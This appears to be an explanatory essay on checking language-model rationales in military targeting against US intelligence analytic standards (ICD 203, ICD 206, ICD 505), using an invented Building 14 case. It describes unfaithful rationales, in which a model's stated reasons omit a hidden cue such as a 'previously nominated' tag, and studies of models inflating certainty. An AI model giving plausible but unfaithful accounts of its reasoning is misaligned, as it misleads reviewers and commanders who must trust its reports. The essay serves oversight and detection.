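# Applying US Intelligence Analytic Standards (ICD 203) to Rationales Written by Language Models

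## What the directive requires and what a model-written rationale is

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) governs how US intelligence agencies write and evaluate analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, issued the current text, *Analytic Standards* (2015). When analysts justify a judgment, meaning a conclusion they draw from intelligence information, analysis and assumptions, they must describe their sources, state how uncertain they are, distinguish facts from assumptions and weigh other explanations.

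A language model, a program that generates text, can produce something very much like such a justification. Given a set of reports and a question, it will usually return a recommendation with reasons. A *rationale* is the text in which a language model gives a human reader reasons for a recommendation. In a military targeting workflow, where staff propose, check and approve objects for attack, a reviewer has to accept or reject the rationale, perhaps with little to go on beyond it and the reports behind it. ICD 203 is the obvious standard to apply. How well it fits depends on what problems its drafters were trying to fix and on how a model produces its reasons.

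### From the Iraq estimate to the present directive

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies approved a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons programs. They had prepared it in under three weeks. Its key judgments included the unqualified statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

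The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent a little over a year investigating what had gone wrong. Its staff reviewed roughly 100,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 200 people. As summarized in *Committee Activities* (2006), the committee found that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. It attributed much of this to a shared presumption that Iraq had an active and growing weapons program. Analysts treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down contrary evidence, and nobody used the agencies' own methods for challenging assumptions, such as red teams (groups assigned to argue against the prevailing view). The committee found no evidence that administration officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments.

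In one chain of inference in the estimate, the agencies dropped the uncertainty of earlier assessments from a later one. They assessed that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of them. That assessment rested largely on an earlier one, that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. The earlier one rested largely on a third, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological activity.

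In 2005 the presidential WMD Commission called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It said that one of the main causes was the agencies' failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions rather than good evidence.

By then Congress had already passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The act was mainly a response to the attacks of September 2001, but three of its sections (1017, 1019 and 1020) deal with alternative analysis, analytic integrity and objectivity. Section 1019, now codified in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to put someone in charge of the quality of finished intelligence who takes no part in producing it. It also lists what a review of a product should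 look at: whether the product draws on all available sources, describes their quality and reliability, expresses uncertainty properly, separates intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgments, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. The first four tradecraft standards of ICD 203 appear in this list nearly word for word.

Director J.M. McConnell issued the first ICD 203 on June 21, 2007. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group that collects such documents, announced it in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* and highlighted McConnell's instruction that nobody should distort an assessment to support a particular policy or audience. James Clapper, a later Director, signed the replacement on January 2, 2015. ODNI has since added two technical amendments. One followed a memorandum of August 2022 and concerns the analytic ombuds,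 an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicization. The other makes agency heads responsible for giving their analysts the yearly training in the standards that Congress required by law in December 2022. Congress tightened that law in December 2025, and the current U.S. Code requires the training to be a dedicated course and the Director to send Congress a yearly list of the products that drew complaints. Neither amendment concerns the content of the standards, and FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a running list of the public directives, still gives January 2015 as the date of ICD 203.

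### The five standards and the nine

Every analytic product must meet five analytic standards:

- Objective: analysts work with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning, and consider contrary information.
- Independent of political consideration: nobody shapes an assessment to suit a policy, an agenda or an audience.
- Timely: the analysis reaches its customers while they can still act on it.
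- Based on all available sources: analysts use all the relevant information and address critical gaps.
- Tradecraft: the product follows the nine tradecraft standards.

The nine tradecraft standards are what people usually have in mind when they speak of ICD 203, and "standard 3" always means the third of these. ODNI's *Objectivity*, an archived web page, has a short version of them that comes to roughly this. Analysts must:

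1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgments;
3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. include an analysis of alternatives;
5. show why the analysis matters to the customer and address its implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgment changes, or stays consistent with, earlier ones;
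8. make accurate judgments and assessments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

ODNI tells agencies to apply these standards in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers. Three paragraphs about one building therefore don't need a chart or a survey of possible futures. Standards 1 to 4 matter most in a text that short, because they concern how a reader can see what a judgment is based on. They also correspond closely to what went wrong in 2002, and not by coincidence.

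### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model produces text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of one. It turns all the text so far into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Training has fixed the settings of that arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them. The arithmetic produces a probability for every possible next piece. The software around the model picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

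A language model writes a recommendation by calculating which words are likely to come next, given its input. If the input is a set of reports on a building, the calculation uses everything in the set, including any stray label left on the file. When the model gives the phrase "very likely" a higher probability than "likely", no step in the process records which input made the difference.

The model produces the rationale in the same cycle, typically a few lines after the recommendation. The text now includes the recommendation, so the probable continuation is whatever people tend to write after a recommendation of that sort, such as a mention of the strongest reports, an assumption, or a caveat. The model learned this pattern from an enormous quantity of human writing. Developers then usually train it further on scores for its answers, and a well-argued answer presumably scores well. Ordinary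 training of this kind doesn't compare the stated reasons with the arithmetic that produced the recommendation, and the people giving the scores can't see that arithmetic in any form they could use.

When a model generates its rationale, the numbers it computed while processing the reports are still available, and later words can depend on them. The rationale may well reflect what drove the recommendation, if only because the best reason for a conclusion is often also what led to it. But nothing guarantees this. A model can describe the reports fluently and accurately even if its description has nothing to do with how the reports, or the label, affected the recommendation.

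Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Because this reasoning is already in the text when the recommendation appears, it can influence the recommendation, which is an improvement on reasons written afterwards. But an input can still influence both the reasoning and the answer without being mentioned in either. Researchers have produced this effect deliberately by planting hints in the input. Asking the model afterwards why it made the recommendation does not settle what influenced it, because the reply is another generated rationale.

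### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the model's recommendation, and *plausible* if a reader who knows the subject finds it convincing. Such a reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness would require comparing the text with the model's computation, which the reader never sees.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because several inputs usually contribute to a conclusion and a rationale may leave out one that mattered only slightly. An unfaithful rationale can also be correct, meaning that its conclusion is true and the reports it cites support it.

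Suppose a model recommends a target largely because a label shows that somebody had proposed it before. A faithful rationale would give that reason, and a competent reviewer would reject it. An unfaithful rationale that cited two solid reports instead of the label would be much more likely to pass review. So if a developer or customer selects for rationales that reviewers find convincing, they may well favor unfaithful ones in exactly the cases where the real reason is a bad one.

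ICD 203 has no standard for any of this. The closest is the first of its five analytic standards, under which analysts must work "with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning" and use techniques that reveal and mitigate bias. That standard applies to how a person reasons before writing. The nine tradecraft standards then cover how to put the result on the page. Under tradecraft standard 8, the message a customer receives should be the one the analyst intended to send, but this line is about clarity and presupposes an analyst with a message in mind.

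For people, this is a reasonable way to divide the work, though hardly a safe one. The Iraq analysts also wrote down their reasons, but those reasons did not include the presumption that did much to produce their judgments. In the terms above, the 2002 estimate was arguably an unfaithful rationale, even though the analysts believed what they wrote. With people, agencies have some means of finding the gap between stated and actual reasons. A colleague can question an analyst, who may then remember something, be embarrassed, or go to the ombuds. Analysts also learn in annual training to watch for the problem. None of these measures has an obvious counterpart for a program that generates the reasons and the recommendation by the same cycle, and nobody in particular has the duty of self-awareness.

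### Building 14

The following case and all its figures are invented. A targeting-support tool built on a language model receives five inputs about a structure called Building 14.

| Input (all invented) | What it is |
|---|---|
| Report A | A second-hand report from a human source, nine days old |
| Report B | Yesterday's phone intercept, which places a commander's phone within 300 metres |
| Report C | This morning's imagery, which shows vehicles and an antenna |
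| Report D | A local social-media post whose writer calls the building a clinic |
| Tag | The words "previously nominated" |

The tool rates Building 14 as "very likely" a militia command post, a phrase that ODNI ties to a probability of 80 to 95 percent. It also gives high confidence, which describes how sound the evidence and logic are, not how probable the conclusion is. The judgment in the rationale rests mainly on reports B and C. The rationale includes the assumption that the commander was carrying the phone, and adds that the judgment would fall to about even odds if he was not. It does not mention the tag.

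Much of this looks like good tradecraft, and a tired reviewer could easily pass it. It includes the main reports, an assumption that the argument depends on, and the consequence if that assumption is false. Standard 3 calls for both the assumption and the consequence, which many human drafts leave out.

The tag means that someone had earlier nominated Building 14, or put it forward for possible attack. It doesn't include who did so, when, on what evidence, or what became of the nomination. Perhaps the proposer had only an earlier version of report A, or a lawyer rejected the nomination because of the clinic. If the tag helped raise the recommendation to "very likely", then an old opinion of unknown quality was treated as evidence for a new judgment, much as the tanker truck was in 2002. A human analyst who noticed the tag could address it in one sentence. ODNI warns analysts to be alert to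 the influence of existing positions, and under standard 7 they explain how a judgment relates to earlier ones.

It is also quite possible that the tag made no difference at all. The rationale could be identical, word for word, in both situations.

Even if B and C support the conclusion, it matters whether the tool also relied on the tag. A mathematical proof can be judged on its merits alone, whatever went on inside the software. But B and C don't entail that the building is a command post. They only make it more probable, and it is hard to say by how much. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers about 28 hectares, which in a town includes a great many buildings. Vehicles and an antenna fit a command post, but they would also fit a clinic with a radio. Someone has to weigh this evidence to decide whether it adds up to "likely" or "very likely", and a reviewer who accepts the tool's judgment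 accepts its weighing too. If the tag contributed to that judgment, B and C don't fully justify the probability the reviewer has accepted. The reviewer will also watch for the wrong evidence. Someone who believes the judgment depends on the phone will expect the tool to abandon it when the phone turns up elsewhere, but a judgment that relies on the tag might not change.

### The form check and the re-run test

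A reviewer can examine a rationale like this one in two ways. In a *form check*, the reviewer compares its text with the standards and the source reports, without running the model again. The reviewer checks that report C shows an antenna, that "within 300 metres" in the intercept hasn't become "inside the building" in the rationale, and that the text doesn't present an assumption as fact. The Senate staff did much the same when they compared the 2002 estimate's key judgments with the underlying reporting, and they found many problems that way. On Building 14, a reviewer who has the full list of inputs will notice that the tag is on the list but missing from the text. That is a reason for suspicion, but a form check can't establish whether the tag affected the model's judgment.

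That requires a *re-run test*, in which a tester gives the model the same case many times with one input changed and compares its recommendations. Repetition is necessary because the model picks words by probability, so two runs on identical inputs can differ by chance. The tester deletes the tag, leaves reports A to D alone, and counts how often the model still answers "very likely". If the count drops clearly, the tag was a hidden cue, an input that shifts the recommendation but is absent from the rationale. The tester can also check what the rationale does contain, for example by adding a line to report B establishing that the commander's driver had the phone and seeing whether the judgment really falls to about even odds.

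The Senate staff could not re-run the 2002 analysis, so they interviewed the analysts. The re-run test serves a similar purpose for a model, but the tester needs the same model version and settings, and an exact record of the input, including the tag. A reviewer with only the finished text has none of these, so unless the unit running the tool saved that record at the time, only the form check is possible.

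## Settling which rules cover the rationale and who answers for it

Before checking the Building 14 rationale against any standard, the reviewer has to find out which standards bind the people who produced it. ICD 203 covers the analytic products of intelligence agencies, and a targeting cell may not belong to one. The duty to tell readers that a machine wrote the text comes from other documents, one of which the White House rescinded in June 2026. A person also has to answer for the judgment if it turns out to be wrong, because the tool can't.

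### Whether the rationale is an analytic product

ICD 203 applies to the intelligence community, which includes the agencies and offices that the National Security Act of 1947 covers and any others that the President, or the Director of National Intelligence together with a department head, designates. The directive exempts only purely law-enforcement information. It does not define "analytic product", so a unit that wants to avoid the standards has some room to argue that its work does not qualify.

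The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) describes the scope more narrowly, saying that ICD 203 governs "finished all-source intelligence products". All-source analysis draws on several kinds of collection, and a finished product is one that analysts have written up for a customer, unlike a raw report. The Building 14 rationale is all-source because its four reports come from four kinds of collection. Whether it is finished depends on where it goes. If it stays with the officer who queried the tool, it is closer to a working note. Once the unit attaches it to a nomination and a commander relies on it to make a decision, it serves as a finished product, even if it is called "tool output". This seems the better reading, though the directive doesn't settle the matter.

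Whether an organization must review its products against the standards also depends on which organization runs the tool. The inspectors looked at the Army's, Navy's and Marine Corps' intelligence centers and at US Cyber Command, a combatant command (a joint headquarters that runs military operations). The three service centers held tradecraft evaluation boards, which review products against the standards, as ICD 203 requires. Cyber Command had no formal duty to hold these boards. It held them voluntarily until March 2020, stopped because of the pandemic, and had not resumed when the inspectors reported more than three years later. During the pandemic, all four organizations also failed to train new and military analysts in the standards.

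The inspectors recommended guidance on evaluation programs for combatant commands, and training in the ICD 203 standards for senior analysts and reviewers at the commands' intelligence centers. They did not conclude that the commands may ignore the standards. Defense officials agreed with the recommendations, and expected to merge eight instructions on intelligence and security training into one by early fiscal year 2024. But if the Building 14 rationale came from a combatant command, the reviewer may be the only person who ever compares it with the standards.

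### How far down the standards reach

The standards may have had no formal standing in Army field units. In War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, Major James Kwoun, an Army officer assigned to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), complained some time after 2018 that the Army had never adopted them. He blamed the belief, which he rejected, that they suit only strategic analysis, where analysts have time and senior readers, and that a brigade staff preparing for the next day's battle can't work that way.

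Kwoun replied that people were confusing the standards with the slow procedures that national agencies use to enforce them, such as layered reviews. His best example is the DIA's Defense Intelligence Digest Note, which is typically one paragraph long. Analysts write it fast, and it still has to meet the standards. He compared it with the work of Army analysts who rush targeting information to a commander. He also described a brigade staff that receives a subordinate unit's statement that the enemy can't operate its tanks for 48 hours because of fuel shortages. The staff can't tell whether this is a single report, an assumption or a conclusion from several reports, so they don't know how much to rely on it.

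His cases are hypothetical and he measured nothing, so they don't show that brigades would make better decisions with the standards. They do answer the objection about time, because distinguishing a report from an assumption takes a few words. The objection is even weaker for a model, which can write a compliant paragraph as quickly as a sloppy one, but a reviewer still has to spend time checking it.

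The inspectors' findings qualify Kwoun's complaint somewhat. By 2023 the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center was holding evaluation boards, so at least one Army organization had adopted the standards. However, it is a service-level center, far above a brigade.

### What "appropriate to its purpose" permits

ICD 203 has analysts apply its standards to each product "in a manner appropriate to its purpose" and deadline. A targeting officer who accepts that the directive applies may still cite this clause, but it does not seem to permit skipping whatever there was no time for.

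The rest of the text doesn't support that. ODNI still requires every product to meet all nine tradecraft standards, so the clause governs only how fully an analyst applies each one. Most of the detailed instructions in the standards use "should", which leaves room for judgment. Only a couple use "must", and those concern how analysts word likelihood and confidence. A short deadline can therefore justify describing two sources and leaving out a third, but not inventing a new term for "very likely".

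For Building 14, this means the rationale can be brief about alternatives but can't ignore the clinic, since a local post reported one. It can probably leave out comparisons with earlier judgments, unless the old nomination counts as the "previously published analysis" in standard 7.

ODNI also lets agencies write supplemental standards for their own missions. According to Kwoun, DIA requires absolute expressions such as "likely" instead of "more likely", and wants its analysts to assess actions, not states of mind. A command that runs a targeting tool could write a similar standard to settle the doubtful points in advance, declaring that any machine-written rationale attached to a nomination counts as an analytic product. Even a command outside the intelligence community could order this for its own staff, although Cyber Command's lapsed boards suggest that voluntary arrangements do not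 last through a staffing shortage.

All this assumes that the 2015 directive is still current, which it probably is. ODNI's list still includes ICD 203, under a notice that the office is reviewing its policies for compliance with "Executive direction". But ODNI has archived that page and no longer updates it, so a more recent change would not appear there. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office would issue a new version, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026.

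### Disclosure before 2026

ICD 203 does not mention artificial intelligence. The closest it comes is the word "methodologies" in standard 1, under which products should identify the sources and methodologies on which their judgments rest. A language model used to weigh four reports and arrive at "very likely" is a methodology in the ordinary sense of the word, so there is a decent argument that the 2015 text already calls for disclosure. But that argument depends on one word, and the standard says only that products "should" identify methodologies.

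The companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), is firmer. It requires every version of a covered product that an agency sends out to contain sourcing information. That directive also dates from January 2015, before people thought of text generators as sources.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) contained the first rule that dealt directly with machine-written analysis. It was the companion to National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's policy on AI in national security. The framework forbade agencies to produce and disseminate reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings sufficient for readers to recognize this.

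Whether the rationale was covered depended on the word "solely". If an officer had corrected a grid reference in the Building 14 rationale before sending it on, a unit could have said that the analysis no longer came from AI alone, even though the model had made every judgment in it.

The same White House document also presumed that AI was "high-impact" when it was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence. Agencies using such AI had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, guard against staff relying on it too much, and establish clear human accountability. A department's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time. Separately, the document prohibited agencies from using AI before a strike to estimate collateral damage, including whether noncombatants were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by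 trained people responsible for the estimates. That prohibition would also have applied to the Building 14 tool if it had gone on to judge whether patients were inside.

Six weeks later ODNI added rules on citing publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. The new standard, ICS 206-01, falls under ICD 206 and replaced a 2017 version that had never been public. Federal News Network quoted Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, as saying that it applies across the intelligence community, to all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also lists all-source products among those the standard covers.

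Pangea Research explains in a guide for investigators that the AI rules treat an AI tool as a source, so the reader needs enough detail to judge how far to trust it. The same model can give different output when its version, settings or prompt changes. Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, a blogger's checklist for analysts, lists the details to record as the tool, its version and relevant parameters, its measured performance and the origin of its training data. Mason, in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a software vendor's blog post, reproduces ODNI's example for generative AI, which gives the name of the platform and the full text of a prompt asking for a report on Beijing in a formal tone.

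That example fits a chat window better than a targeting tool. In the Beijing case, the user typed everything the model received, apart from whatever the platform added. With Building 14, the officer may have clicked a button, and software then assembled the reports, the tag and some standing instructions. Quoting what the officer typed would tell the reader almost nothing, so it would be more useful to quote the complete input, including the tag.

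Whether ICS 206-01 covers the whole Building 14 rationale is also debatable. Report D is a public post, so the standard covers it, but reports A to C come from classified collection. If the model is a commercial product, one can argue that it is itself a commercially available service and needs a citation whatever it was reading. A unit that had built its own model could argue that the standard applies only to report D.

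ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505), which Avril Haines signed on January 17, 2025, filled much of this gap. Recipients of intelligence data must be told, for example through a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" it. That wording is much broader than "solely", so correcting a grid reference would not remove the requirement. The directive allows exceptions where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent notification, so a coalition partner might receive the Building 14 text without a watermark.

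ICD 505 also has an exemption that matters for targeting. For intelligence offices within a larger department, the directive exempts AI only if the department supplies it, it serves no intelligence purpose, and it does not run on the intelligence community's networks. A tool that reads intercepts to decide what a building is would seem to serve an intelligence purpose, but a unit could be tempted to call it an operations tool, and whether the reader learns about the machine would then depend on that label.

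### After NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The October 2024 framework existed to carry out NSM-25, so it very likely counts as "associated guidance". That would mean its ban on unmarked AI-only analysis was rescinded too.

NSPM-11 does not replace the ban with another rule. It requires testing and evaluation of AI systems, which must be reliable and controllable, and its paragraph on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Neither passage requires anyone to warn the reader of a report. A new rule could come from the guidance the memorandum orders. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90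 days, by September 3, and there was to be a classified annex. The National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing such systems within 120 days. The governance policy does not appear to be public as of early December 2026, and the classified annex won't be. A reviewer with the right clearance should ask the unit's chief AI officer for both, because either could contain a warning requirement or an exemption from one.

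The administration justifies the change on grounds of speed. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House described NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an advocacy group, objected that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights and privacy while they speed up. For machine-written analysis, there is some merit in dropping a ban that a token edit could evade, provided that the broader duty in ICD 505 survives.

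Whether ICD 505 is still in force is arguable. ODNI wrote it to advance the goals of NSM-25, and a strict reader could count it as "associated guidance" too. But ODNI issued it under its own legal authorities, including the National Security Act. NSPM-11 also orders agency heads to update their existing policies, which would be strange if the memorandum had already abolished them. ODNI amended ICD 505 after January 2025 to reflect several of President Trump's executive orders, and kept the duty to inform recipients. FAS marks directives as withdrawn when ODNI withdraws them, and it had not marked ICD 505 as withdrawn in July 2026.

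It is nevertheless unclear whether part of ICD 505 still binds agencies. The directive requires a risk framework for the whole intelligence community that incorporates, at a minimum, the use restrictions in NSM-25 and its companion, which included a ban on unmarked AI-only analysis. The document containing that ban no longer has force, so a lawyer could defend either answer on whether agencies must follow it. The duty to inform recipients does not depend on that document, and neither does ICS 206-01, which rests on ICD 206.

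Congress has not filled the gap directly. Its December 2025 changes, in the authorization act for 2026, dealt with training in the analytic standards and with reporting complaints. On AI, the law as of April 2026 requires the Director to maintain policies on how agencies acquire, build and use such systems. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, these must cover documentation and audits, but the Director decides whether they require a warning to readers. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, has a section on the National Security Agency's authority to correlate, evaluate and disseminate certain intelligence. That section could affect who produces analysis, but it has no legal force unless the bill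 is enacted.

ODNI may issue more rules. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the office was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed AI adoption for cybersecurity and other technical tools.

### What agencies do in practice

Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed in a speech on April 9, 2026, that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, during a year in which it had more than 300 AI projects. Ellis also described plans for AI to help draft key judgments and check drafts. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described a report with no human involvement.

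An analyst could still have chosen the question, read the result and approved it if the report was "generated by AI", but not if there was "no human involvement". Going by Ellis's remarks, the CIA produced the report in 2025, when the October 2024 framework was still formally in force. If no analyst took part, the agency would have needed to warn readers and, if the report was finished intelligence, to follow the full set of high-impact practices. Neither account describes what readers saw on the report.

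The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, reportedly labels the products that its machines make without human help. This is unconfirmed, and a reviewer should not assume that a person wrote an unlabeled text. Agencies are under pressure to make more such products. In mid-2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

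### Who is accountable

The rules are clearest on accountability, at least inside the intelligence community. Under ICD 505, personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they derive from AI. ODNI also requires that staff be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace what the AI recommends, which makes this accountability fair. If the software only lets the Building 14 reviewer click "accept" or "defer", the reviewer can reasonably object that the unit has assigned them responsibility without the means to exercise it.

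ICD 203 requires the head of each intelligence agency or office to ensure that its products properly apply the standards. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on civil liberties and privacy at every level of command. Someone at the top is therefore always accountable, but the rules are vague about the people below, because "personnel" could mean the officer who queried the tool, the analyst who forwarded the text, or the reviewer who approved it. Each of them can sincerely believe that another has judged the evidence.

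*AI and Expertise*, an article Martin wrote under a pen name for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on other people to observe and interpret what they can't see themselves. When a cell has a model weigh the Building 14 reports, it delegates a second time. The commander agreed to the first delegation but may not know about the second. Disclosure is how the commander learns of it, and a named person in the chain has to take responsibility for the result.

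A reviewer who accepts the rationale adopts its judgment, including the "very likely" and the "high confidence". A reviewer willing to confirm only that the reports are quoted correctly should write exactly that and leave the judgment for someone else to adopt.

### Proposals to amend or replace the directive

McMahon would amend ICD 203 to keep the analyst responsible, and Pfaff would amend it to make products disclose what AI contributed and which prompts the analyst used. ICD 505 and ICS 206-01 already contain much of this, so the case for an amendment depends on the benefit of putting these duties in ICD 203 itself. Agencies must run programs that evaluate their products, with the ICD 203 standards as the core criteria, so evaluators would grade products on a duty in ICD 203 but might not on one in ICD 505. This favors McMahon's proposal more than Pfaff's, because none of the nine tradecraft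 standards covers who is responsible, while standard 1 already refers analysts to ICD 206 for describing sources.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, would also keep the standards and modernize them. The contributor objects that relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth of the nine standards, on page six of an eight-page document. This objection has little to do with AI, but readers have less reason to assume that a correct paragraph is useful when a model can produce endless correct paragraphs.

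Other proposals from 2026 would replace the finished document with a log for the reader to audit. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, takes a position close to this in *Software-Defined Intelligence*. The work calls for investments and policy changes to support a new kind of tradecraft, and warns that without them the agencies may become obsolete before they realize it.

In the Building 14 example, the rationale omits the tag, but a log of everything the model received would include it. A log would also preserve what a tester needs for a re-run. But a log doesn't make a judgment, and a commander with ten minutes can't read one. It also wouldn't show why the model gave "very likely", since it records only inputs and outputs. Someone would still have to write and sign a short text with a conclusion. A command would do better to require both a brief document for the person deciding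 and a log for the person checking. ICD 505 partly covers this, since it requires AI systems to be auditable and, as far as practicable, the data to be traceable from input to output.

### A disclosure line for Building 14

With the rules in this state, the safest course is to write a disclosure that would satisfy the strictest rule, whether or not it binds the unit. For Building 14, the disclosure could read as follows, with all details invented.

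> A language model (Tool T, version 4.2) wrote this rationale and chose its ratings, and no analyst has edited it. The model received reports A to D, the tag "previously nominated", and the targeting cell's standing instructions. Nobody has re-run the case to test whether the stated reasons produced the rating. The cell holds the full input and settings. The chief of the cell adopts this judgment and answers for it.

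The first two sentences meet the duty in ICD 505 and would also have complied with the 2024 ban. The third serves the same purpose as the quoted prompt in ODNI's Beijing example. Somebody has to copy it from the stored input, because a list the model compiles itself could omit the tag, just as the rationale did. No rule requires the fourth sentence, but without it a reader may take the word "rationale" to mean that the reasons are known to be the real ones.

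A unit will be most reluctant to complete the last sentence, which should stay blank until a specific person agrees to it. If nobody does, the rationale isn't ready to go to the commander.

When time is short, the cell can shorten the line to "Machine-written, unedited, untested; inputs A to D plus a prior-nomination tag; chief of targeting cell responsible". The "appropriate to its purpose" clause allows this. The shortened line still gives the commander a reason to ask who first nominated the building and what happened then.

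## Checking how the rationale describes its sources

The disclosure line for Building 14 lists what the model received, but a commander can't tell from it how good any of it is. Report A could be a secondhand eyewitness account or a rumor that somebody started on purpose. Standard 1 of ICD 203 addresses this problem, and ODNI's companion directive on sourcing, ICD 206, gives the details. A reviewer can check most of what the two directives require with only the rationale and the four reports.

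### Source descriptors and summary statements

To meet standard 1, analysts write a *source descriptor*, a brief account of a single source's strengths and weaknesses. For Building 14, the main factors in ODNI's list become questions like these.

| Factor | Question for Building 14 (an invented case) |
|---|---|
| Access | Did the source of report A see the building, or only hear about it? |
| Validation | Has anyone checked that source against other reporting? |
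| Motivation and bias | Would the source of A, or the writer of D, gain from a strike or from preventing one? |
| Age and continued currency | Would something true nine days ago still be true? |
| Denial and deception | Could the commander have lent out the phone to mislead whoever tracks it? |
| Technical elements of collection | How precisely can the intercept in B place a phone? |

The list also includes accuracy, completeness and expertise. ODNI writes that descriptors "may include" these factors, so a description needs only the two or three that matter.

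Analysts must derive an intelligence report's descriptor from the report, and if they change it substantially, they must indicate the change and give a reason. They may write their own descriptor only for publicly available material, such as report D. They must also add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or whenever a judgment or confidence level depends on one.

The *source summary statement* describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a set, which ones are most important to the key judgments, and which ones corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them.

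In time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, ICD 206 lets a unit send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it with that sourcing within 30 days. The reissued version helps whoever studies the file later, but it comes too late for a reviewer who has to decide before a strike.

The directive also defines a source broadly, as anything that "contributes to, affects, or is used to evaluate" the basis for the analysis, and its examples include a data record. If the tag "previously nominated" helped produce the rating, the tag was a source and needed an endnote.

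### The form check on reports A to D

Suppose the four reports carry the following notes, all invented.

| Report | Notes on the source (all invented) |
|---|---|
| A | The source heard from a relative that militia officers meet in the building. Nobody has validated the relative. |
| B | The phone network gives a position accurate to 300 metres. Nobody identified the user's voice. |
| C | The resolution is too low to identify the type of antenna. |
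| D | No issuing unit. The post is five weeks old, from an account that mostly covers road closures in the district. |

The reviewer starts by finding every report that the rationale cites. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing asks how anyone could verify that language models comply with ICD 203 when they may fabricate sources. The reviewer has only four reports here, so an invented fifth is easy to spot. The rationale is more likely to cite the tool's own summary of report A, although ICD 206 calls for the most original source. The writer of report D could also delete the post, so the unit has to keep a copy for at least a year.

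Next, the reviewer compares each report with the sentences that cite it. Report C supports "an antenna" but not "a military antenna". Some models fail at this much more often than others. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as who runs a company, and gave seven model configurations the same search results. The cited page contradicted 1.0 percent of graded answers from the best configuration and 9.4 percent from the worst. Models often answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening the page, and those answers were outdated more often. When the researchers put the full page into the prompt, one model endorsed none of 50 outdated claims about sports, down from 14. The reviewer may therefore want to ask whether the targeting tool gives the model whole reports or extracts.

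The reviewer then compares the descriptors with the reports' own caveats. If the rationale calls A "a reliable human source", it has dropped the note about the relative, which ICD 206 allows only with a stated reason. Models regularly lose caveats like this. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on paraphrasing sentences from radiology reports, and 24 to 38 percent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. For scientific findings rewritten as news, the figure reached 75 percent. Across the rewriting tasks, most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Another model scored the results. It matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual annotator did, but the annotators agreed only weakly with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

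Repeated rewriting made this worse. One model raised the certainty of 20 percent of the medical sentences when it first paraphrased them, and of 40 percent after five rounds. A targeting file can easily go through several rounds of rewriting, from the collector's report to a database summary to the tool's digest to the rationale. In 2002, without any software, the agencies lost their caveats about the tanker truck in much the same way.

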